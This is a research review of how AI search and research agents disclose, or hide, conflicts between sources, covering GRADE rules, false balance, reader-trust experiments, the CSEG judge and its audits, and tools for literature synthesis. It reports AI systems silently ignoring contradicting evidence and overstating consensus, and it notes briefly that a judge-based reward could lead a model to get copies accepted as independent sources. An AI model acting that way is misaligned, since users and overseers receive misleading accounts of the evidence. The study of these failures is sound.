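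Before looking at the results, reviewers write down a few reasons why studies might differ, ideally no more than three, and predict the direction of each difference. They then check how far apart the estimates are, whether their confidence intervals overlap, and whether they fall on different sides of a threshold that matters. If one of the reasons they wrote down convincingly explains the differences, the reviewers report each group of studies separately. Otherwise they give a single summary and, if the inconsistency is serious, lower their rating of its certainty.

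The threshold is probably the most useful part for an AI report, because it shows which disagreements affect a decision. Guyatt and colleagues discuss 13 trials of a local painkiller given around the time of knee replacement. The I² statistic was 95 percent, which suggests very high inconsistency. But 12 of the 13 trials favoured the treatment, so the inconsistency hardly matters if the question is whether the treatment reduces pain at all. It does matter if the question is whether the treatment reduces pain by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, since only eight trials found a reduction that large.

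A health ministry that sends help when more than 5 percent of clinics have shortages would send it whichever of the three clinic studies it used. If its threshold is 20 percent, it would send help based on study C but not on study A or B, so the report has to tell the ministry about the conflict. An agent often won't know the threshold, but it can attribute each figure to its study so that readers can apply their own.

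Guyatt and colleagues are sceptical of explanations that reviewers come up with after seeing the results, and they trust comparisons within one study far more than comparisons between studies. Both points count against explaining the clinic figures by C's wider definition, since an agent would probably notice the definition only after noticing C's higher number. However, the direction of the definition's effect is certain, which is not true of most such explanations. Without a separate count of complete shortages in study C, the report should write that the definition "may explain much of the gap", not that the gap exists "because" of it.

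When an explanation for a disagreement is only just credible, GRADE reviewers can show both the combined and the separate results, or put one in the summary table and the other in the text. Either way, they should acknowledge that the decision was close. An AI report can adopt that requirement directly.

### Equal space for unequal evidence

Disclosing a disagreement can mislead readers if it makes unequal sides look equal. Journalists call this false balance, and climate science is the familiar example. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. An article that quotes one scientist who agrees and one who doesn't gives half its quotes to a group that makes up at most 3 percent of the field. Van Antwerpen and colleagues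 cite earlier research in which such dissenting voices made the science seem less certain and reduced people's trust in scientists. The sentence "Sources disagree on whether humans are causing climate change" would have the same effect.

Wikipedia's due weight rule requires editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. If reputable sources contradict one another and are about equally prominent, an article should describe both sides. Editors usually leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. An AI report can likewise indicate how much support each view has. It can also avoid naming one supporter per side, because that makes a near-consensus look like a disagreement between two people.

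The rule of due weight can work against a correct minority view at first, because a new finding has no prominence on the day it appears. Wikipedia accepts this, and an editor who can prove an unpopular view has to get it published elsewhere first. That makes sense for an encyclopedia that doesn't publish original research. But people often ask a research agent what the evidence shows, including the newest evidence, and an agent that followed prominence alone would tell them what most people had already written.

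Prominence is also difficult for an agent to measure, since copies of one study can look like broad support.

### Allotting space by evidence and independence

A rule better suited to research agents would have four steps:

1. Trace the pages back to their evidence roots, and treat all the pages from one root as one source.
2. Check whether the remaining sources share a method, dataset or interest that could make them all wrong in the same direction.
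3. Give every finding that could change the reader's decision at least one sentence, with its source and its evidence.
4. Give any further space to the side with the stronger evidence, and tell the reader that it is stronger.

Under this rule, a report on climate change would give nearly all its space to human causes because of the evidence, not the number of scientists who agree. It would give a dissenter with new measurements a sentence about those measurements, and leave out one who merely calls the finding debatable. The 97 percent consensus figure is still worth reporting, because an agent that can't assess a climate model itself has good reason to rely on people who can.

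The third step lets a report include warnings that are probably mistaken. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe unlikely outcomes that would have severe effects, since risk depends on consequences as well as probability. A single credible warning that insulin will run out deserves a sentence even if four forecasts are reassuring.

Weighing a disagreement is harder when many independent studies conflict with the best one. Suppose 40 pages put the share of clinics with a drug shortage at around 12 percent, and all of them trace back to eight surveys by separate teams, with results from 10 to 13 percent. Another page describes an inspection in which researchers checked the shelves at 60 clinics and found that 15 of them, or 25 percent, had run out of a drug. A company that sells stock-tracking software paid for the inspection.

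The inspection should get about as much space as all eight surveys together, rather than the one forty-first it would get by number of pages or the one ninth it would get by number of studies. All eight surveys asked clinic managers over the telephone, and managers may not know about every shortage or may not want to admit to one. Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence most robust when several independent lines of it agree, and eight surveys that could share one bias are closer to a single line. The report should also describe the inspection's faults. It covered only 60 clinics, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 14 to 36 percent, and its funder would profit from a high figure.

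The report might read, "Eight telephone surveys of clinic managers found shortages in 10 to 13 percent of clinics. The only study that checked the shelves found them in 25 percent, but it covered just 60 clinics, and a company that sells stock-tracking software paid for it. Managers may under-report shortages, so the true share could well be above 13 percent."

The rule determines what goes into that passage, but not which figure is right. That depends on how much managers under-report, which none of the nine studies measured. The rule also relies on the agent to trace the pages and compare the methods correctly. A mistake in either step would change the balance without any visible sign, so the report should state how it grouped the evidence, as the passage does with "eight telephone surveys".

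### What stated doubt does to readers

The best evidence suggests that whether readers trust a report less for admitting doubt depends on the wording. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others saw a sentence saying that the estimate was somewhat uncertain and could be "somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the combined effects of the two wordings across the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with a bare number.

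| | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers noticed the range, but it barely reduced their trust. The vague sentence made the number seem twice as uncertain and reduced trust much more, although it contained less information. Adding only "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect on how uncertain the number seemed, so readers learn little about uncertainty from a report that relies on those words.

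Readers also paid little attention to how wide a range was. In an experiment that halved or doubled the range, they found the number about equally uncertain whatever the width. A report that gives a range should therefore also state whether it is wide enough to matter.

The researchers repeated the test on the *BBC News* website with 1,531 readers. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an article's unemployment rate of 3.9 percent made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

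A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), tested a much wider range on a more alarming subject. In spring 2020, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Giving a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number slightly at most and didn't affect trust in the source, while saying only that the figure was uncertain could lower both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range also had minimal impact on trust in projections of future deaths.

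Other results are less encouraging. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than those who saw one number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older research in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

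All these experiments concerned doubt about a single estimate. Readers may react differently when two experts contradict each other. Van Antwerpen and colleagues studied this with 105 students, 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public. The students each read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone of equal rank called the findings debatable. In all three groups, readers trusted the original scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the dissenter's expertise was in another field.

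Vested interests made less difference. The online and public samples largely ignored them, even when the article named an employer that stood to gain. For the students, the paper's abstract reports no effect on trust in the scientist, but its results section reports a small one (6.32 against 6.05 out of 10). Readers probably won't reliably infer a conflict of interest from an affiliation, so a report should state it, as in "a company that sells stock-tracking software paid for it". The students also answered only about two-thirds of the factual questions correctly, even though the articles were around 50 words long, so few readers would remember a dissenting study from a paragraph deep in a 20-page report.

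Every article in that experiment included a dissenter, so the experiment didn't measure how much trust a scientist loses when one appears. None of these experiments used answers written by an AI system. Readers might see a range from a statistics office as honest but the same range from a chatbot as a sign that it failed to find the answer. Or they might trust the chatbot more for admitting uncertainty. The existing results are a good reason to prefer numbers to vague caution, but developers can't use them to predict how much trust an AI report would gain or lose.

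### The clinic studies in one paragraph

Suppose that the agent has read studies A, B and C in full and that the user wants to know where to send emergency deliveries. The report could include this paragraph:

> About 11 percent of clinics have completely run out of at least one drug (95 percent interval: 8 to 14). This figure pools study A, which found 10 percent, and study B, which found 12 percent. Study C found shortages in 30 percent of clinics, but it also counted partial shortages. The wider definition may explain much of the gap, though C gives no separate figure for complete shortages to confirm this. The 11 percent figure is the better guide for emergency deliveries, because a clinic with some stock left can usually wait. C's figure is better for planning regular supplies. The search covered only pages in English and did not establish whether A and B surveyed any of the same clinics.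 If they did, the interval is too narrow.

The preference comes with a reason that the reader can reject. If they think a clinic with two days of insulin left can't wait, they have the information they need to choose 30 percent instead.

The last two sentences cover only gaps that could change the figures. The reader can look up whether A and B overlap, whereas a general warning that AI systems make mistakes would apply to every report and give them nothing to check.

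A report with 30 disagreements can't give each one more than 100 words. It can discuss at that length only the ones that affect the user's decision and cover each of the others in a clause, such as "12 percent, or 10 in an earlier survey".

### If the reader sees only the summary

Many people will read only the opening summary. ODNI requires an analysis to open with a clear main message and to acknowledge significant contrary information. Contrary information that could change what the reader does belongs in the summary, next to the claim it affects. For the clinics, one sentence is enough: "About 11 percent of clinics have completely run out of a drug, while a study that also counts partial shortages found 30 percent." The explanation and the agent's doubts about the search can come later, unless those doubts are serious enough to undermine the main figure.

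GRADE lets reviewers put one result in the table and the other in the text, and they can expect a guideline panel to read both. This is riskier in an AI report because a user may paste the table into a slide without the text.

When the summary has room for only one figure, precise wording can often keep it from contradicting other sources. "One in ten clinics has run out of a drug" fits on a slide and is consistent with study C, but "one in ten clinics has a drug shortage" contradicts it. If no wording can reconcile the sources, as with the ministry and the pharmacists' association on insulin, the headline should be that they disagree.

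### When hedging becomes useless

"Drug shortages may affect a number of clinics" would be true whether 1 percent or 90 percent of clinics had shortages, so no reader could act on it and no later study could prove it wrong. A useful hedge gives the direction, size or cause of a possible error in a figure. For example, "Probably an underestimate, because managers may not report every shortage" gives the direction and the cause.

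If every sentence in a report contains "may" or "suggests", readers can't distinguish the disputed claims from the settled ones. Cattan and colleagues found models expressing doubt even where the sources agreed. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. They also ask authors to report findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain carefully why they included them. An agent could likewise cut weak claims that matter little instead of softening them.

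## What detects a hidden conflict, and what makes systems disclose it?

To detect a hidden conflict, a checker has to compare the answer with every page the agent retrieved, including pages the answer doesn't cite. Zhao and colleagues designed such a check and used it to audit 256 correct answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao. They identified 54 answers whose retrieved pages conflicted, and 32 of those answers didn't mention the conflict.

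Getting a system to disclose the conflict is harder, and researchers have tried most remedies only on short answers. The few results for long reports are mixed. Singha Roy and colleagues cut the share of overstated conclusions by more than half when they combined full documents with detailed instructions. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues told three tools to list the sources that contradicted each claim, but all three still overstated the agreement in the literature (*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, 2026).

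### Four runs with the same right answer

Zhao and colleagues compare four search runs that all arrive at the correct year, 1945. The table shows which runs would pass each type of check.

| What the run does | Check of the answer | Check of the citations | Check against all retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites two independent sources | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cites three pages that share one evidence root | Pass | Pass | Fail |
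| Retrieves conflicting evidence and ignores it | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Cites conflicting evidence as support | Pass | Fail | Fail |

In the third run, the contradicting page has no citation, so a citation check never opens it.

Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch also use answer checks to train search agents, mainly rewarding a correct final answer. All four runs would earn the same reward, so an agent that picks the right side has no incentive to mention the conflict.

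### Six checks in a fixed order

Zhao and colleagues call their framework CSEG, short for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding. Its input is a question q, the retrieved documents D and the answer a with its citations. Its output is a label y from 1 to 7 and the path p that led to it:

R(q, D, a) → (y, p)

An LLM judge checks each answer against up to six layers, using a separate prompt for each layer. It stops at the first layer the answer fails and uses that layer's number as the label. An answer that fails none is labeled 7. The table shows how the layers apply to the clinic studies.

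| Layer | What the answer needs | A clinic answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | The core claim cites a real page on the same subject | "About a tenth of clinics have a drug shortage," with no citation |
| 2. Several sources | At least two cited pages support the claim | The same sentence, citing only study B |
| 3. Independence | The support comes from at least two evidence roots | The same sentence, citing study B and a news article about it |
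| 4. Conflict | The pages agree, or the answer acknowledges that they don't | The same sentence, citing A and B but ignoring C |
| 5. Scope, if the pages agree | The answer claims neither more nor less than the pages support | "About a tenth of clinics and hospitals have a drug shortage," after a search that found only A and B |
| 5. Attribution, if they conflict | The answer names the source of each position | "Estimates differ, but about a tenth of clinics have a drug shortage." |
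| 6. Weighing, if they conflict | The answer gives a sound reason to prefer one source, or explains why it can't choose | "A and B found about a tenth and C found 30 percent, so the share is certainly 30 percent." |

The judge tests independence by tracing each cited page's support for the claim back to its origin. Two pages share an evidence root if one reposts or paraphrases the other, or if both rely on the same press release or dataset. Identical figures and quotations suggest a shared root. Separate interviews or measurements count as separate roots, even when they concern the same event, but an article that only summarizes other outlets adds no new root.

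An answer can pass the conflict layer by saying vaguely that information varies. Attribution is a stricter test, and we count an answer as disclosure only if it passes that test.

The judge's prompt counts differing figures or definitions as conflicts, and compatible extra details as agreement. A judge could reasonably classify the clinic studies either way, depending on how closely it reads study C.

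The fixed order can also penalize good disclosure. Suppose an answer about insulin cites one source saying the health ministry rules out a shortage and another saying the pharmacists' association is certain there will be one. If the judge takes the ministry's forecast as the core claim, the answer fails at the second layer because the claim lacks a second supporting source, and the judge never evaluates the answer's clear account of the disagreement.

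For the weighing layer, the prompt ranks official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, companies and personal blogs. Schuster and colleagues argued that no such ranking suits every context, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their authority labels aren't universal. The prompt also accepts an answer that leaves the conflict unresolved, if it explains what evidence is missing.

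CSEG has one clear advantage over SmoothScore, which uses only the documents a report cites. An agent can't avoid CSEG's conflict check by not citing a contradicting page, though the check still misses pages the agent never finds.

CSEG also evaluates only the core claim of a single answer, whereas a long report may have 30 important claims. Answers on Zhao and colleagues' benchmark went through an average of about 4.5 layers, so checking 30 claims at that rate would take roughly 134 judgments, each with the retrieved pages in the prompt. That many judgments may be reasonable for an important report, but nobody has shown that the method works on a report that long.

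### The audit of 256 answers

The Yuanbao answers had already passed an automatic check for correctness. The table shows where each one stopped.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several sources, too few evidence roots | 85 | 33.2% |
| Ignored a conflict | 32 | 12.5% |
| Acknowledged a conflict but didn't attribute the positions properly | 16 | 6.3% |
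| Misstated the scope of sources that agreed | 9 | 3.5% |
| Weighed the sources badly | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every layer | 85 | 33.2% |

The 12.5 percent probably understates how often answers ignored a conflict. Another 112 answers (43.8 percent) failed before the judge reached the conflict check, and some of these may also have ignored one. Of the 144 answers that reached the check, 22 percent failed it. If the other 112 ignored conflicts at the same rate, the total would be about 57 of the 256 answers. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 32 to 144.

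Conflicts were present in 54 of the 144 answers that reached the check. Of those 54, 32 ignored the conflict, 16 acknowledged it without proper attribution, one attributed the positions but weighed them badly, and five passed every layer. So only six, or one in nine, properly told the user who disagreed with whom.

But some of the 32 silent answers may have been harmless. They all passed the correctness check, so the page they left out was probably often wrong or out of date. Cattan and colleagues would allow an answer to omit such a page, while CSEG counts the omission as a failure. A search assistant that gives a town's current population without mentioning last year's figure could get a label of 4.

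The rate could also be too low because the audit included only correct answers. An assistant that overlooks contradicting pages will sometimes follow the wrong one, and the audit left those answers out. The data are mainly Chinese and come from one service, so Zhao and colleagues warn against assuming that other services have the same failure rates.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

Too few real answers failed at the later layers to train or test a judge, so Zhao and colleagues built more examples. They kept real questions and retrieved pages, planted documents when a case needed a contradiction or an independent source, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen layer or pass every layer.

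At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of web clutter found 90.5 percent of the planted documents with no false alarms. A judge trained on these examples could have learned to look for short, tidy documents instead of contradictions. Zhao and colleagues then made the planted documents resemble the pages around them, and the rule no longer found any.

They built 1,856 examples and kept 1,160 after three large models and human experts checked them. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, labeled 38 percent of these correctly before training and 84 percent afterwards. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much larger model, scored 87 percent without special training but used more than six times as many tokens. Other models did badly, including Gemma-4-31B, which scored 22 percent in its high-effort reasoning mode, no better than if it had answered "5" every time.

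Learning from explanations helped but was not enough by itself. Qwen3-4B scored 55 percent when it learned from a larger model's explanations and verdicts, and 74 percent when it learned only from rewards for correct verdicts. It reached 84 percent only when it learned from the explanations first and the rewards second. According to Zhao and colleagues, the reward indicates whether a verdict is right but not why.

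The trained judge was better at checking attribution (F1 of 0.98) than at deciding whether the answer had missed a conflict between the pages (0.85). F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms. Cattan and colleagues likewise found that models had trouble recognizing the type of disagreement.

These scores may overstate how well the judges perform. The human experts removed 332 examples because they disagreed with the large models' verdicts, so the benchmark contains fewer disputable cases than real answers would.

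Judges look much less reliable when they have to evaluate a whole report. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted one known fault into a copy of each research-run record and finished report, then had 14 models score each original and its faulty copy. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. On reports, GPT-5.3-Codex did best, succeeding 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

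A judge that gave both versions the same score also failed, so a coin toss isn't the right comparison for these figures. Many failures may have been ties, in which the fault didn't change the judge's score. That is still a serious weakness in a program meant to find faults.

The judges improved when they scored only the altered passage instead of the whole report. Using a list of separate criteria for both, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0 to 55.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5 to 56.9 percent. The criteria mattered too, since Gemini reached only 23.2 percent on single passages when it gave one overall score instead.

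None of the 17 fault types in *Time to REFLECT* is a hidden source conflict. The closest is collecting relevant evidence but leaving it out of the answer. Hidden conflicts might be harder to detect than most of these faults, because scoring one passage at a time helps only if the fault is visible in that passage. A judge can't tell that "12 percent of clinics have a drug shortage" hides a conflict unless it also has study C. A useful judge probably needs both a narrow question and all the retrieved pages, as in CSEG.

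LLM judges also produced many of the published disclosure rates for AI systems. A rate may therefore be low partly because the judge missed disclosures, or high partly because it missed conflicts.

### Rewarding a model for its use of evidence

Zhao and colleagues then used their trained judge to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write better answers. The search results were fixed, so Qwen3-8B could change only how it used them. Its reward was (y − 1)/6, which runs from 0 for an answer without a valid citation to 1 for a full pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played no part in the reward, judged answers to the same 512 questions before and after training.

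| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| Too few evidence roots | 123 | 172 |
| Ignored a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| Failed on scope or attribution | 53 | 123 |
| Weighed the sources badly | 20 | 33 |
| Passed every layer | 25 | 50 |
| Mean label | 2.83 | 4.19 |

After training, the mean label rose by almost half, but the number of answers that ignored a conflict also rose, from 63 to 110. This happened because more answers reached the conflict check. The share of those answers that failed it fell slightly, from 39 percent of 161 to 35 percent of 316. A difference of 4 points could easily be chance in samples of this size, so the experiment provides little evidence that the model became more likely to disclose a conflict.

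Most of the visible improvement was in citing sources at all. The number of answers without a valid citation fell by 166, though many of these presumably failed at a later layer instead. The number that passed the conflict check rose from 98 to 206, but that includes answers whose pages agreed, which the published counts don't list separately.

The reward may explain the weak effect on conflicts. An answer that cites two independent sources and ignores a contradicting page already earns 0.5, and mentioning the conflict without attributing the positions raises that only to 0.67. A developer who mainly wanted disclosure could increase the reward for mentioning a conflict, though this might also teach the model to report conflicts where there are none.

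Some answers couldn't truthfully get a label above 3 because all the supporting pages in the fixed search results shared one evidence root. The only way to score higher was to get the judge to accept copies as independent sources, so the reward could encourage the false agreement it is meant to prevent. A full agent could search for a second root, but Qwen3-8B couldn't.

The experiment used one small model and short answers to single questions. The reward also did not measure accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues claim that the model used evidence better, but not that it answered correctly more often.

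### Merging opinions before the model writes

Another approach is to settle what the sources jointly support before the writing model starts. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. One model reduces each review to a set of opinions, such as "performances: positive" or "pacing: negative". A formula merges the opinions from all the reviews, and a second model writes a summary from the merged opinions.

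The formula comes from belief merging, a branch of logic. Let Kᵢ be the opinions in review i, and let ω be one possible overall verdict on the film. The distance d(ω, Kᵢ) measures how far the verdict departs from that review, and f combines the distances:

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

The method picks the verdict with the smallest D. If several verdicts tie, it averages them.

Dissent can be lost when opinions are merged into one verdict. Suppose seven critics praise the acting in a film and three pan it. If f adds the distances, "positive" has a total distance of 3 and "negative" has 7. The method picks "positive", and the three negative opinions are lost before the second model starts writing. Aghaebe and colleagues present merging as an alternative to majority voting, but with a plain sum and only two possible opinions, it gives the same result as a majority vote on each aspect of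 the film. Only an even split would be a tie and come out as mixed.

Other choices of f also have problems. If f takes the largest distance instead of the sum, one dissenter among ten critics produces a tie on the acting, and the summary would describe opinions as mixed, just as it would if the critics were evenly divided.

The results were good for weak models but less good for the strongest. GPT-4.1 rated each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it preserved the contrast between opposing opinions. The table compares merging with Fusion-of-N, in which the model combines all the reviews as it writes.

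| Model | Combining during writing | Merging before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging helped the Llama models, which often produced incomplete summaries when they had to combine the reviews themselves. It made little difference to the Qwen models, and GPT-5's score fell by 1.5 points. GPT-5 may have lost contrast because it no longer had the original reviews, but the smaller models didn't have them either, so the drop remains unexplained. A research agent built on a strong model might therefore gain nothing from merging, or get worse.

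Aghaebe and colleagues capped the summaries at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so the method is untested on long reports. It also suits film criticism better than research. The extracted opinions don't include the critic's name or reasons, so the second model can't attribute a view to anyone. In the clinic example, "shortages are rare" would get two votes for it, from studies A and B, and one against, from C. The merged claim would be that shortages are rare, and it would omit C's wider definition.

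### Keeping the positions apart

Other remedies keep conflicting claims separate until the model writes. The simplest is to have the model name the type of conflict first. In Cattan and colleagues' test, this more than doubled the share of disputed questions that one Google model handled properly. EvidentialRAG calculates a conflict score before it answers. Both methods were tested only on short answers.

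ConflictRAG, a 2026 system for detecting and resolving conflicts in retrieved text, also considers the authority of sources. According to Zhao and colleagues, it doesn't check whether the sources rely on the same original evidence. A system without that check could treat ten articles about study B as ten independent objections to study C.

Shi and colleagues' survey includes debate between model instances as a strategy, which could also help. If one instance had to defend study C, its 30 percent figure would at least come up. The final merge could still omit that figure, for the same reason that merging film opinions can omit three critics, so a debate helps the reader only if the report includes the losing argument.

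*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a remedy designed for long reports. Munin, an open-source research assistant, runs on a research group's own computers. For a long report, it divides the question into sub-questions, reads 25 to 30 papers in full and records each finding in a note with fixed fields: the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation, the reference and the sub-question number.

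The fixed fields let Munin compare findings without using a model to detect conflicts. Fischer and colleagues point out that the agent writes its report section by section, so two papers with contradictory values may never be in its context together. Munin groups the notes on each sub-question, compares their values and flags any difference. The writing model can then report both values, resolve the conflict or tell the user the matter is uncertain.

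For the clinic studies, Munin would have three notes under one sub-question, with the values 10, 12 and 30 percent. A simple comparison would flag the difference even if the model had read studies A and C days apart. The quotation from study C might also include its definition, which the writing model would then have because it works from the original quotations instead of a paraphrase.

Munin can still miss conflicts or leave them out of the report. If the agent files study C under a different sub-question, such as "supply problems in primary care", Munin won't compare it with A and B. It also won't detect a conflict between two rival theories of why shortages happen, because they have no values to compare. And because the writing model is allowed to resolve a flagged conflict, it could report only the 12 percent figure unless its instructions require it to include the other value.

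Fischer and colleagues highlight that Munin raised one model's accuracy on 199 literature questions from 38.7 to 87.4 percent, and that it usually declined to answer when they removed the necessary paper from its collection. These results don't settle whether the notes work, because neither measures whether Munin's long reports disclose conflicts. The paper's abstract mentions no such test.

### Requiring a list of contradicting sources

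Al Kalbani and colleagues did test long texts, using 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. A team that included one of the researchers had already reviewed and classified the same articles by hand, which provided an expert account for comparison. Codex (with GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM each received all the articles and wrote a synthesis of about 3,600 to 7,500 words.

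The prompt contained many of the safeguards one would want. It required a source and page for every claim, and did not allow the tools to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. Each tool also had to write about areas of agreement and disagreement, and end with a ledger listing, for every theme, the main claim, the supporting sources, any sources that contradicted or qualified it, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

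Two experts scored the texts without knowing which tool had written each one. They found the texts largely accurate, with average accuracy ratings between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5. But all three tools described areas of agreement with more confidence than the articles justified. NotebookLM's text even described an "absolute consensus", despite the explicit rule.

The test shows only that requiring a ledger, even alongside strict rules about consensus, didn't stop the tools from overstating agreement. The texts might have been worse without a ledger, but every tool had the same prompt, so there is no version without one to compare. The experts' five criteria also didn't include the handling of conflicts as such.

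The ledger may have been less effective because the prompt asked for it at the end, when a tool had probably already written its account of the agreement. A ledger written first might work better because it could influence the text.

The tools also overestimated how much attention articles gave to the subject. In a separate task, they recorded how each article used the term "Spanish plume". They correctly identified all 18 articles that discussed it in depth, but Codex classified 79 percent of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77 percent and Claude 40 percent. If a tool makes the same mistake while writing a synthesis, a claim that many authors repeat in passing will look like one that many authors have studied.

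Accurate quotation didn't prevent these errors. A script confirmed that every quotation Codex and Claude gave in that task matched its article word for word. Running the script would show a reader that the quotations were real, but not that an article had only mentioned the subject in passing.

The 1968 paper that first described the Spanish plume mechanism defines the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. One synthesis instead described it as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do. The synthesis had followed one side of a conflict over what the term means. A citation to one of those articles would support its description, and Al Kalbani and colleagues count this among the errors that no citation audit would catch. It took experts who knew the original definition to notice it.
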